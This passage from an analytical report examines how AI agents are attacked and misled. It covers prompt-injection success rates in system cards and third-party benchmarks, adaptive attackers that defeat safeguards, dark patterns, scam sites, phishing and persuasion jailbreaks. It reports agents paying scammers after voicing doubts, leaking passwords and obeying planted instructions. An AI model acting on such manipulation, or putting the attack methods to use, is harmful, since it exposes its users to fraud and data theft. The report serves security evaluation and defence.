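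*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes an agent looking for cheap flights. A website might tell the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, and a defence could catch that instruction. Or the site might promise to refund 90% of the fare after three days. The promise contains no instruction, and if it were true, the agent would be right to buy the ticket.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 language models in 60 invented cases. In each case, a model working as a research agent received a misleading document from a search and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Claude Sonnet 4 did best but included 61.7% of the documents, and the worst models included 98.3%. Documents about fake charities were the most effective, with 18 of the 19 models including all ten.

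GPT-4.1 passed along far fewer of the documents when it had outside evidence. It passed along 90.0% by default, 45.0% when it also saw a sentence refuting the claim, 25.0% when it saw a warning about the source, and 6.7% when it saw both. But Schlichtkrull wrote these refutations and warnings for documents he knew to be misleading. The best automated fact-checking systems at the time judged only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly.

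The experiment also included no honest documents. A model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, so the results can't show whether the warnings made models better at telling false documents from honest ones or just more suspicious of all documents. Without the warnings, a model often had little besides the document itself to judge by. People are also bad at spotting lies without outside evidence, and a language model can write a false document in a style that seems trustworthy.

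Schlichtkrull writes that "persuadability is a feature, not a bug," because to be useful, an agent has to believe some of what it finds. Bigger models were not reliably better at choosing what to believe, and in several model families the smaller ones passed along fewer of the misleading documents. Schlichtkrull notes that education does not reliably protect people from misinformation either.

### Which part people share

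We can separate the two problems by imagining an agent that always knows where every word came from and which sources may give it orders. Forged reasoning and the order hidden in the CV would both fail, because the agent would see that a stranger had written them. A clerk might believe an absurd letter but would not mistake it for their own thoughts, so this part of the weakness is specific to present language models. The gates and Penman's marks show that engineers can reduce it considerably, but they cannot yet eliminate it against attackers who adapt.

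People also judge messages partly by style. A clerk may trust an email because it sounds like the finance director, and the managers in the strip-search calls believed a stranger who said he was a police officer. But those managers knew they were listening to a voice on the telephone, and someone who knows how a message arrived can at least ask whether the sender is who they claim to be. A model has no reason to question the sender if it has already mistaken the message for one from its user.

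The forged quotations that fooled Claude in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment involve both problems. If the software marked the whole email as coming from outside, the mark would show the agent that the quoted approval was only an outsider's copy. The agent could not ignore all such copies, because suppliers quote the manager's real messages when they reply. It would have to look for the original in the manager's sent mail, as a clerk would.

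The false bank details would deceive the clerk and the agent in the same way, even though both would know that the email came from outside. If the email matched a genuine one in everything they could see, the theorem about indistinguishable requests would apply to both.

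## How often attackers succeed against AI agents

A forged email that exactly matches a genuine one will fool both a clerk and an AI agent, but most attacks are not that good. AI developers measure how many attacks succeed and publish the results in system cards, which describe how a company tested a new model. Anthropic gives the most detail. When VentureBeat compared three companies' disclosures in February 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had benchmark scores but no success rates for repeated attempts, and Google's card for Gemini 3 reported only improvements over earlier models. The published results are therefore mostly about Claude models, and most of the testers were Anthropic staff or firms working with the company.

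An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds 20 times, which is 2% of attempts. The rate by scenario is also 2% if all the successes came in two scenarios, but 20% if each came in a different one.

### Browser agents since August 2025

Agents that browse the web are especially exposed, because any page or advertisement can carry an attack and the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. In August 2025, Anthropic began a limited trial of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a user's browser. It reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. Later tests gave these results, all as shares of attempts:

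| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With Anthropic's strongest safeguards at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, up to 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, same scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| July 2026, same scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
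| September 2026, same scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

The headline success rates are not directly comparable, because the attacks and the safeguards changed along with the models. The rate fell from 23.6% to about 1%, rose to 31.5% with Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026), and then dropped to zero. In November, Anthropic used a program that tried and combined many known techniques. In July, it used attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and selected environments in which the agent was sure to see the attack. The 1.4% and 31.5% figures also differ because only the first includes safeguards.

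Comparisons within a single test are more informative than comparisons across tests. In November, Anthropic ran the new attacks against both the original safeguards and the improved ones. With the older model, Sonnet 4, the original safeguards let 10.7% of attacks through and the improved ones let through 2.0%. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 but keeping the original safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%. So improving the safeguards lowered the rate more than upgrading the model.

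The July test shows that newer or more powerful models are not always harder to fool. Attacks on Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's most powerful models, succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards, while the mid-range Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also notes that Opus 4.8 was less robust as an agent than Opus 4.7.

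The safeguards in the 2026 tests, called auto mode, have two layers. Probes scan whatever the agent reads for planted instructions, and a separate classifier checks each action the agent is about to take and blocks dangerous ones. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off, so no customer uses it in the configuration that gave 31.5% or 3.70%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that attackers' zero success rate holds only with auto mode on. Anthropic explained in September that the attacks in this test were developed against Opus 4.7, so an attacker who had practised against auto mode itself might have done better.

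### The Gray Swan benchmark

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It built a benchmark from the attacks with help from several developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The version in Anthropic's July card had 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, in 28 scenarios. An attack counts as successful if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

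Anthropic reports that attackers given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5 and a 5.5% chance against Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the rate for 15 attempts against Opus 5.

By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 did best, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models.

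The same model, Opus 5, scored 4.8% this time, more than twice its July figure. The new attacks probably explain most of the rise. Anthropic had also begun testing with its filters for hacking and biology requests on. These filters pass some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that they made little difference on the benchmark.

The comparison between companies has some weaknesses. A model attacked in the competitions usually does worse on the benchmark, because the attackers tailored their attacks to it, so Anthropic left such models out of the September results. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards against prompt injection, while the public versions of other companies' models may have had some, which would favour the other companies. Anthropic also chooses which benchmarks go into its cards. Still, these weaknesses can't easily explain such a wide gap.

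Attackers' success also depends on the type of task. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other software tools. An inbox assistant that reads and sends email through such tools would be in the safest group, at least against these attacks.

### The Trajectory Labs test

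Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The test compared two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused harm such as fraud or the theft of private data.

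None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% with Codex's automatic review on and 19.03% in Codex's "Full Access" mode.

The testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so all these models faced them for the first time. Such attacks might work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, which makes the result more impressive. But Anthropic knew the weaknesses of Opus 4.7 and could have trained its successors to avoid them. Trajectory Labs connected both products to its own browser software, so the test did not include either company's browser protections. OpenAI had also updated its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the results.

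The test provides little evidence about how much auto mode helps, because attacks on the Claude models rarely succeeded even without it. The average success rate without auto mode was 0.09%, which is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of the three models.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, tested auto mode's classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7%, counting both the attacks Apollo had shared with the company and others it had withheld. In a separate experiment with 1,053 human testers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands. So the earlier result of zero depended heavily on the models themselves ignoring the attacks.

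GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in both of these tests than against the direct injections OpenAI had trained it on, where its failure rate was 0.05%.

### What zero successes can establish

An attack that works once in a thousand attempts will often fail 720 times in a row. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures and no successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

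(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a model that ignores an attack once will probably ignore it again. If the repeats added no information, the bound would be about 4%, the figure for 72 attempts. The right figure is between the two and depends on how much the model's behaviour varies between runs.

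The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's browser test in July. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23%, and counting only the 129 scenarios gives 2.3%.

These bounds are the highest rates that fit the results reasonably well, and the true rates may be much lower. But the difference between the bounds matters to a company that faces many attacks. An agent that met 1,000 similar attacks in a year would fall for about four at a rate of 0.4% and about 40 at 4%.

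The more cautious bound also makes the contrast with OpenAI less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83% is only slightly above 4% and has its own margin of error. If only the scenarios count as independent, the test does not clearly separate Codex's automatic review from Claude Code's auto mode, although the difference from 19.03% remains clear. The Claude models also do better on the much larger Gray Swan benchmark.

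Calculations of this kind don't cover attacks from a different source. The 720 attempts are a sample of what Trajectory Labs' attackers could devise against Opus 4.7, so they can't give an upper limit on how often someone who spends a month studying auto mode would succeed.

### Repeated attempts

For a thief who keeps trying, the calculation used earlier for a repeated forgery gives a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> of at least one success in *k* independent attempts. The Gray Swan results are all lower than this formula predicts:

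| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rounding can't quite explain the gap in the last row, because the lowest single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2% is 0.15%, which would still give 2.2% after 15 attempts.

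The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always worked in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, an attacker would succeed 2% of the time with either one attempt or 15. The real results are between that extreme and what we would expect if each attempt were independent.

Anthropic's July browser test shows this clustering more clearly. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in about 48 of 1,290 attempts. Those successes came in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts worked. If the successes had been independent, they would have been spread over about 40 scenarios.

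This is partly good news for an agent's owner, because in most scenarios the agent withstood all ten attempts, and more attempts of the same kind might not have succeeded. But an attacker who finds one of the weak scenarios doesn't need many attempts, and can also use what he finds against other people's agents, since every customer has the same model.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

Fernando Irarrázaval, a programmer, invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal secrets it held. According to Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. The contest cost Irarrázaval $500 in model fees, and Google suspended his account because of the volume of incoming email.

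If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. But everyone was attacking the same assistant for the same kind of prize, so the contest was more like one scenario attempted thousands of times. Contestants made about three attempts each on average, so they had little chance to learn from failure. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", takes the result as a sign that developers' training of their models is working, but he doesn't consider it enough evidence to let an agent do anything irreversible.

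The assistant also had an easier job than most. Its instructions were never to reveal credentials, run commands, change its own files or send data elsewhere because of anything in an email. These rules are easy to follow if no legitimate sender asks for such things by email, but an office assistant couldn't do its job under them.

Opus 4.6 did far worse against attackers when it operated a computer through the screen than when it worked in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In the coding environment, attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model used the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those last two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later tests of this kind. If this test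 also had 14, each scenario shifts the rate by about seven points.

Later models did much better on the screen-based test. With 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards, attackers succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in one against Opus 5.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the 2026 results came from attacks developed against a different model, whereas an adaptive attacker develops attacks against the target itself. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. By adjusting their methods to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants, in which the human attackers beat every defence they faced.

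Those were mostly researchers' defences rather than the layered protections of commercial products, and the models were older. But a persistent attacker also succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against the email assistant described earlier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had done very well against fixed emails.

Gray Swan trains its attacking program, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then lets it make 200 attempts at each scenario against the newest ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Gray Swan then strengthened Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. In September, Anthropic reported that the stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and in all 40 scenarios. Switching on the probes lowered the rate to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

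Anthropic regards this as a stress test because Shade had practised on the same scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and become easier to detect with repeated attempts. These are fair points, but an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on his own account, where the victim won't see the failed attempts. He still has to guess the victim's instructions and what else is in the inbox. The 18.21% also excludes auto mode's second layer, the classifier that checks actions, which might have stopped some of the remaining attacks.

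In September, Anthropic's filter for hacking requests passed some of the requests meant for Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to fool. The original version of Shade also succeeded more often in September, in 2.68% of attempts, most likely because of these hand-overs. The hand-overs can't fully explain the 90.93%, however, because the stronger attacker also defeated Opus 5 itself.

The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and every success came through requests handed over to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That may make Fable 5.1 look better than it is, since the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. The filter was meant to prevent misuse by customers, but by handing requests to Opus 4.8 it made the agent easier for outsiders to manipulate. Anthropic says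 it is working on how its filters interact.

Some earlier figures were wrong. Gray Swan discovered that it had left reasoning on in its tests of the newest Claude models "without thinking", which were meant to measure them without reasoning before each answer. For Opus 5 in the screen-based test, the July card gave an attack success rate of 0.39% without thinking, and the corrected figure in September was 3.57%.

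Willison reports that in August 2026 a security researcher still got past the safeguards of a leading AI coding product. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious program if a project's instructions presented installing it as an ordinary step in running the tests, and a human programmer might well install it too.

### A floor or a rising price

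Published attack success rates don't appear to be approaching a floor. If they were, successive models should improve less and less on the same attacks and end up failing on much the same cases. On the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts was 6.5% against Fable 5, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1, while it was above 24% against most other companies' models. Models that can do similar work differ so much that most of these failures can't be an unavoidable result of being useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

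Whether the risk is falling depends on what an attack costs. If each attempt costs a thief $1, the single-attempt rates in the July benchmark imply that one success would cost about $32 on average against GPT-5.6 Sol and $500 against Opus 5. A thief seeking a $500 refund would no longer profit from attacking Opus 5.

Those averages assume that the thief picks his scenarios at random. In the 11 browser scenarios where Opus 5 was vulnerable without safeguards, a success would have cost him a little over $2. His main expense is then finding a weak scenario, or training an attacker as good as the stronger version of Shade. If that training cost $50,000, an invented figure, it would not be worth spending on a single refund, but spread over 1,000 victims it would come to $50 each.

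The evidence that risk is falling is strong for attackers who reuse known tricks, which now fail almost every time against the best-protected agents. It is much weaker for attackers with the resources to develop new ones. System cards report how often attacks succeed but not the resources used to develop them, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the resources needed for a successful attack are growing faster than attackers' tools are improving.

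The tests also leave out much of the manipulation whose success rate might be impossible to reduce to zero. Anthropic defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in what the agent reads, so a model could resist every attack in these benchmarks and still pay a forged invoice.

The attack success rates also don't show how much legitimate work the safeguards block. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, told Anthropic that the classifier had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Presumably some of the blocked actions were dangerous and others were things the programmers wanted done, but the figure doesn't separate them.

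## People and AI agents tested on the same deceptions

To find out whether people or AI agents are easier to fool, researchers have to give both the same task on the same web page. The few who have done this mostly used dark patterns, which are web designs that trick or push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A typical example is a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to a flight booking. If an assistant books the flight with the box still ticked, the website has manipulated a delegate, and the manager pays a small amount for unwanted insurance.

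### Shopping among dark patterns

For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) wrote a browser extension that inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 real websites, including those of Amazon and Starbucks. They recruited 29 people, mostly young and well educated, for what they called a simulated shopping experiment. Each person did 10 to 20 tasks, such as adding a particular jacket to the basket, and 25 of the 29 thought the tricks came from the websites themselves. Five AI agents worked through all 313 tasks.

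People avoided 67.5% of the tricks. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5, avoided 68.3%, and the others avoided between 62.4% and 66.0%. The overall difference between people and agents was not statistically significant.

The same tricks tended to work on people and AI agents. Fake popularity claims and attempts to shame the shopper rarely succeeded. People avoided only 17.6% of the tricks that hid a fee or other information behind a link, and agents avoided 8% to 15%. Pre-ticked boxes fooled people more than half the time and agents even more often. Several participants said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex, which works against a pop-up advertisement but not against a box that they have to notice and untick.

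Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) got a very different result in *DECEPTICON*. They tested agents and 200 people on 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. People fell for about a third of the tricks, as in *SusBench*, but most of the agents fell for around 70%. The agents completed nearly all the tasks on trick-free versions of the artificial sites, so the sites themselves weren't too hard for them.

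Three of the same models appear in both studies. The table gives the share of tricks that people and agents fell for.

| | *SusBench* | *DECEPTICON*, artificial sites | *DECEPTICON*, real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.7% | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.0% to 37.6% | 68.3% | 67.5% |

### Why the two studies disagree

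People did about equally well in both studies, so the results differ only for the agents. One possible reason is that Cuvin and colleagues, when making their artificial sites, had an AI agent attempt each task and used the result to make the trick harder. This may have selected for tricks that work on agents in particular, though they ran only one round to avoid fitting the tricks too closely to one agent. It can't be the main explanation, because the agents did nearly as badly on the real sites, where nobody had adjusted the tricks.

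The instructions probably matter more. In *SusBench*, they were specific, and the tricks usually promoted something the user hadn't asked for, such as a free trial, so an agent could avoid many of them by keeping to its instructions. In *DECEPTICON*, an agent might have to buy the "best" air fryer, so a claim that one model is popular or about to sell out looks like a reason to choose it. Agents in *SusBench* avoided about 93% of fake popularity claims, whereas those in *DECEPTICON* fell for 60% to 94% of such tricks. People in *DECEPTICON* fell for only 18%, so they were much better than agents at discounting a shop's own claims when the choice was left to them.

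The two studies also ran the models in different software. *SusBench* ran GPT-5 and Gemini in Browser Use, a program that gives the model a screenshot and a labelled list of the buttons and links on the page. *DECEPTICON* ran them in a simpler program, and the one agent there that used Browser Use had the lowest failure rate, 59.6%. *DECEPTICON* concludes that the weakness lies mainly in the models, but it didn't test any model in more than one program. *SusBench* did this with Claude Sonnet 4. In Browser Use, the model avoided 93% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 66% when it had only screenshots, probably because the list included a close button that was hard to see. But it avoided only 47% of disguised advertisements in Browser Use, compared with 84% with only screenshots, and in some of these cases the list had left out the word "Advertisement" printed above the button.

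*DECEPTICON* also reports that more capable models are easier to manipulate. The share of tricks that Qwen2.5-VL fell for rose from 38.5% at 3 billion parameters to 73.7% at 72 billion. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer raised its share from 37.6% to 71.2%, though longer reasoning made no difference to OpenAI's o3.

Part of this rise is misleading. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in about half or more of its attempts it neither fell for the trick nor finished the shopping. An agent that never reaches the checkout can't fall for a ticked box there. But one example suggests that reasoning can also do harm. With little time to reason, Gemini closed a pop-up urging it to buy a particular air fryer, dismissing the pop-up as "classic marketing". With more time, it closed the pop-up but later wondered whether the advertisement was a clue that the product was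 good, and bought it.

### Newer models in biased shops

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), the closest study to a retest on 2026 models, suggests the opposite about capability. It used nine online marketplaces, each built in a neutral version and a version that steered buyers towards products the platform preferred, through sponsored listings, delayed prices and similar methods. Each request had exactly one best product. Agents from five model families bought it 78.6% of the time in the neutral marketplaces and 17.3% of the time in the steering ones.

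Larger models and longer reasoning helped agents resist steering. In the general store, the three sizes of GPT-5.6, from smallest to largest, bought the best product 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time under steering. Longer reasoning raised the rate for the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 90.0%. All three models could finish a purchase, so these results avoid the problem with the smallest Qwen model. However, steering is milder than most dark patterns, and a steered agent asked for a laptop still buys one, just not the best one.

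When Li and colleagues expanded the catalogue to 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, even GPT-5.6 Sol with long reasoning bought the best product 90% of the time in the neutral shop but 0% in the steering one. In all 50 attempts in the steering shop, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the requirements but wasn't the best. People might well do the same, since few shoppers read 88 pages, but the experiment compared agents only with other agents. The failure was avoidable, since GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 80% of the time when software made it establish what the user wanted before browsing and check its choice before paying.

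### A person watching the agent

A person and an agent can also work as a pair. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern, each on its own website. They then had 22 people do half the tasks alone and, for the other half, watch recordings of Operator, an early OpenAI product and the most careful of the six agents. Participants could stop a recording if they disagreed with what the agent was about to do.

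Averaged over the 16 types, people avoided 72% of the tricks when shopping alone and 85% when supervising Operator. Supervision improved the result for ten types, made no difference for four and worsened it for two. The figures for each type are rough because each comes from only about eleven people. Participants also avoided some tricks by abandoning the shopping when Operator did something unexpected.

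Without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people supervised it, they avoided the first 11 tricks 98% of the time. On the five where Operator had asked for confirmation, they often let it continue and avoided the trick only 54% of the time, though this was better than the 33% they managed alone. These five included a confusing question about sharing data and a suggestion that the user had to register.

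Supervising an agent also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing manipulation less often than when they worked alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent picked, including one who said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

People and agents made their mistakes for different reasons. People skimmed or went along with common website requests. Some agents noticed the problem but carried on because fixing it wasn't part of the task. For example, Claude 3.7 saw that a box for sharing information was already ticked and concluded that it didn't need to untick it. When a website added an unrequested duplicate item to the basket, 70% of people working alone removed it, while Claude 3.7 noticed the duplicate and paid for both.

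### One dangerous command among many

A person who approves an AI agent's actions may be the last safeguard after an attacker has fooled the agent. Before Anthropic made auto mode, its automated check, the default in its coding product, it measured how closely people look at these approval requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a routine approval request, though it would not actually run.

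The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

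This experiment tested whether people paid attention to the commands they approved, not whether they could resist a deceiver. Nobody lied to the testers or gave them a plausible reason to approve the command, and anyone who read it carefully could have seen the danger. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and they might have read more carefully if their own projects had been at stake. Anthropic, which ran the study, also developed and sells auto mode. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, so the comparison covers only failures to block dangerous commands.

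Records of real use suggest that users of the coding product are inattentive too, like the paid testers. They approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are presumably safe, so the high approval rate is partly justified. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved each action and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

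### Recognising a scam and paying anyway

Victims of dark patterns usually lose a few dollars or some privacy. Several groups have also tested AI agents on fraud aimed at people, but without human participants.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites that victims and authorities had reported, and gave six language models ordinary errands on them, such as booking a rental or applying for a job. Most were their developers' smaller, cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, paying or handing over what the scammer wanted on 11% of the sites, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worst, at 35%. The models completed between 94% and 100% of the errands on 53 honest websites built the same way, so they weren't avoiding scams by refusing to act.

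When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had fooled them. In 45% of the runs where a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that a site required a payment of 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles, then paid it. Agents that voiced a concern and proceeded usually cited the user's request as their reason, as if asking for the bonus meant agreeing to any fee.

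The agents had doubts but didn't treat them as a reason to stop, whereas in the truth-default account of how people are fooled, doubt never arises. The agents went ahead on 28% of the sites that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. Developers may have trained models more thoroughly to protect passwords than to question a fee.

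One added sentence told the agent that some websites may be scams and that it should check before paying or sharing details. In the three models tested, this lowered the share of scams that succeeded by 24 percentage points and the completion of honest errands by only 3, so the agents had become better at telling scams from honest sites. But when the researchers allowed two of the models to look at other websites to verify what they saw, neither did so once in 100 runs.

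All of these scams were detectable because the researchers made sure a warning sign appeared before the agent paid, though they had to add one to about half the sites. Outside the study, a fake shop may look ordinary until the goods fail to arrive. The 11% to 35% range therefore measures mistakes that better judgement could have prevented and doesn't cover frauds that look just like honest business.

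The password manager company 1Password found the same gap between recognising a threat and avoiding it. Its benchmark, *SCAM*, tested eight models on 30 workplace scenarios, and their safety scores ranged from 35% to 92% (Meller 2026, *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*). The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, clicked a link to a fake Microsoft login page, entered the user's real password, and only then warned that the address looked wrong.

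Giving the models a 1,200-word guide to thinking about security raised their scores to between 95% and 99%. Serious failures, such as giving away a password, dropped from 287 to 10 across all runs. The guide didn't mention any of the scenarios, but the same company wrote both. Meller also gives no figures for how often the guide made models balk at harmless email. Still, no trial of staff training has come close to this improvement, and the guide took effect at once.

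Without the guide, every model failed the same scenario on every run. The user asked the agent to forward a colleague's meeting notes to someone who had missed the meeting, and the notes contained database passwords. Nobody was trying to mislead the agent, so the failure was a mistake rather than the result of manipulation. A hurried human assistant might also have forwarded the notes without reading them, but eight people would probably not have made that mistake in 24 out of 24 attempts.

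### Counting refusals as well as leaks

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) paired each phishing page with a genuine one, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, seven models gave account details to the wrong site in 19.9% to 76.7% of phishing cases. They failed to sign in at no more than 13.7% of genuine sites.

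When the agents were asked only to sort an inbox, they leaked less but also completed fewer genuine requests. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of genuine requests it left undone rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Ahmed and colleagues count the undone requests as false refusals. That seems harsh, since the user hadn't asked the agent to sign in anywhere, and a careful human assistant might also have left those requests for the manager.

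The leak rates also slightly overstate how often the agents trusted an impostor. In one of the eight kinds of phishing case, the page had the correct address but an unencrypted connection. Signing in to such a page is still a mistake, but a different kind. Claude Opus 4.8 signed in at 90.6% of these pages, and without them its leak rate would have been about 23% instead of 31.2%.

Most models leaked less often and completed more genuine logins when the researchers gave them the official address and told them to compare it with the link. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate for genuine logins rose by 23 percentage points. The agents rarely made this comparison unless told to.

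### Persuasion techniques

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested classic persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority and reminders of earlier commitments, on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. One of the researchers, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, is known for describing these techniques. The model complied with 33.3% of requests it was designed to refuse when the researchers asked plainly, and with 72.0% when they used persuasion.

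In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier work on a larger scale, with 126,000 conversations across three newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Compliance rose from 35.3% without persuasion to 51.3% with it, according to PsyPost, and the effect appeared in all three models. This increase of 16 percentage points is less than half the earlier 39, and the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that newer models seem harder to sway. But the two increases aren't strictly comparable, because both the models and the experiment changed.

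The researchers call this weakness "parahuman" because techniques that work on people also work on models. They didn't make the same requests of people, however, so the experiments can't show whether people or models are easier to persuade. The persuader was the model's own user trying to get round the developer's rules, and an agent might respond differently to flattery in a stranger's email.

Email experiments suggest that the techniques that work best on agents may differ from those that work best on people. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, gave six agents phishing emails from old public collections, and the agents handled every one safely. The researchers then had a language model write new emails and repeatedly improve its methods according to how each agent responded. Four of the six agents did much worse against these emails, while Claude Sonnet 5 still caught all of them.

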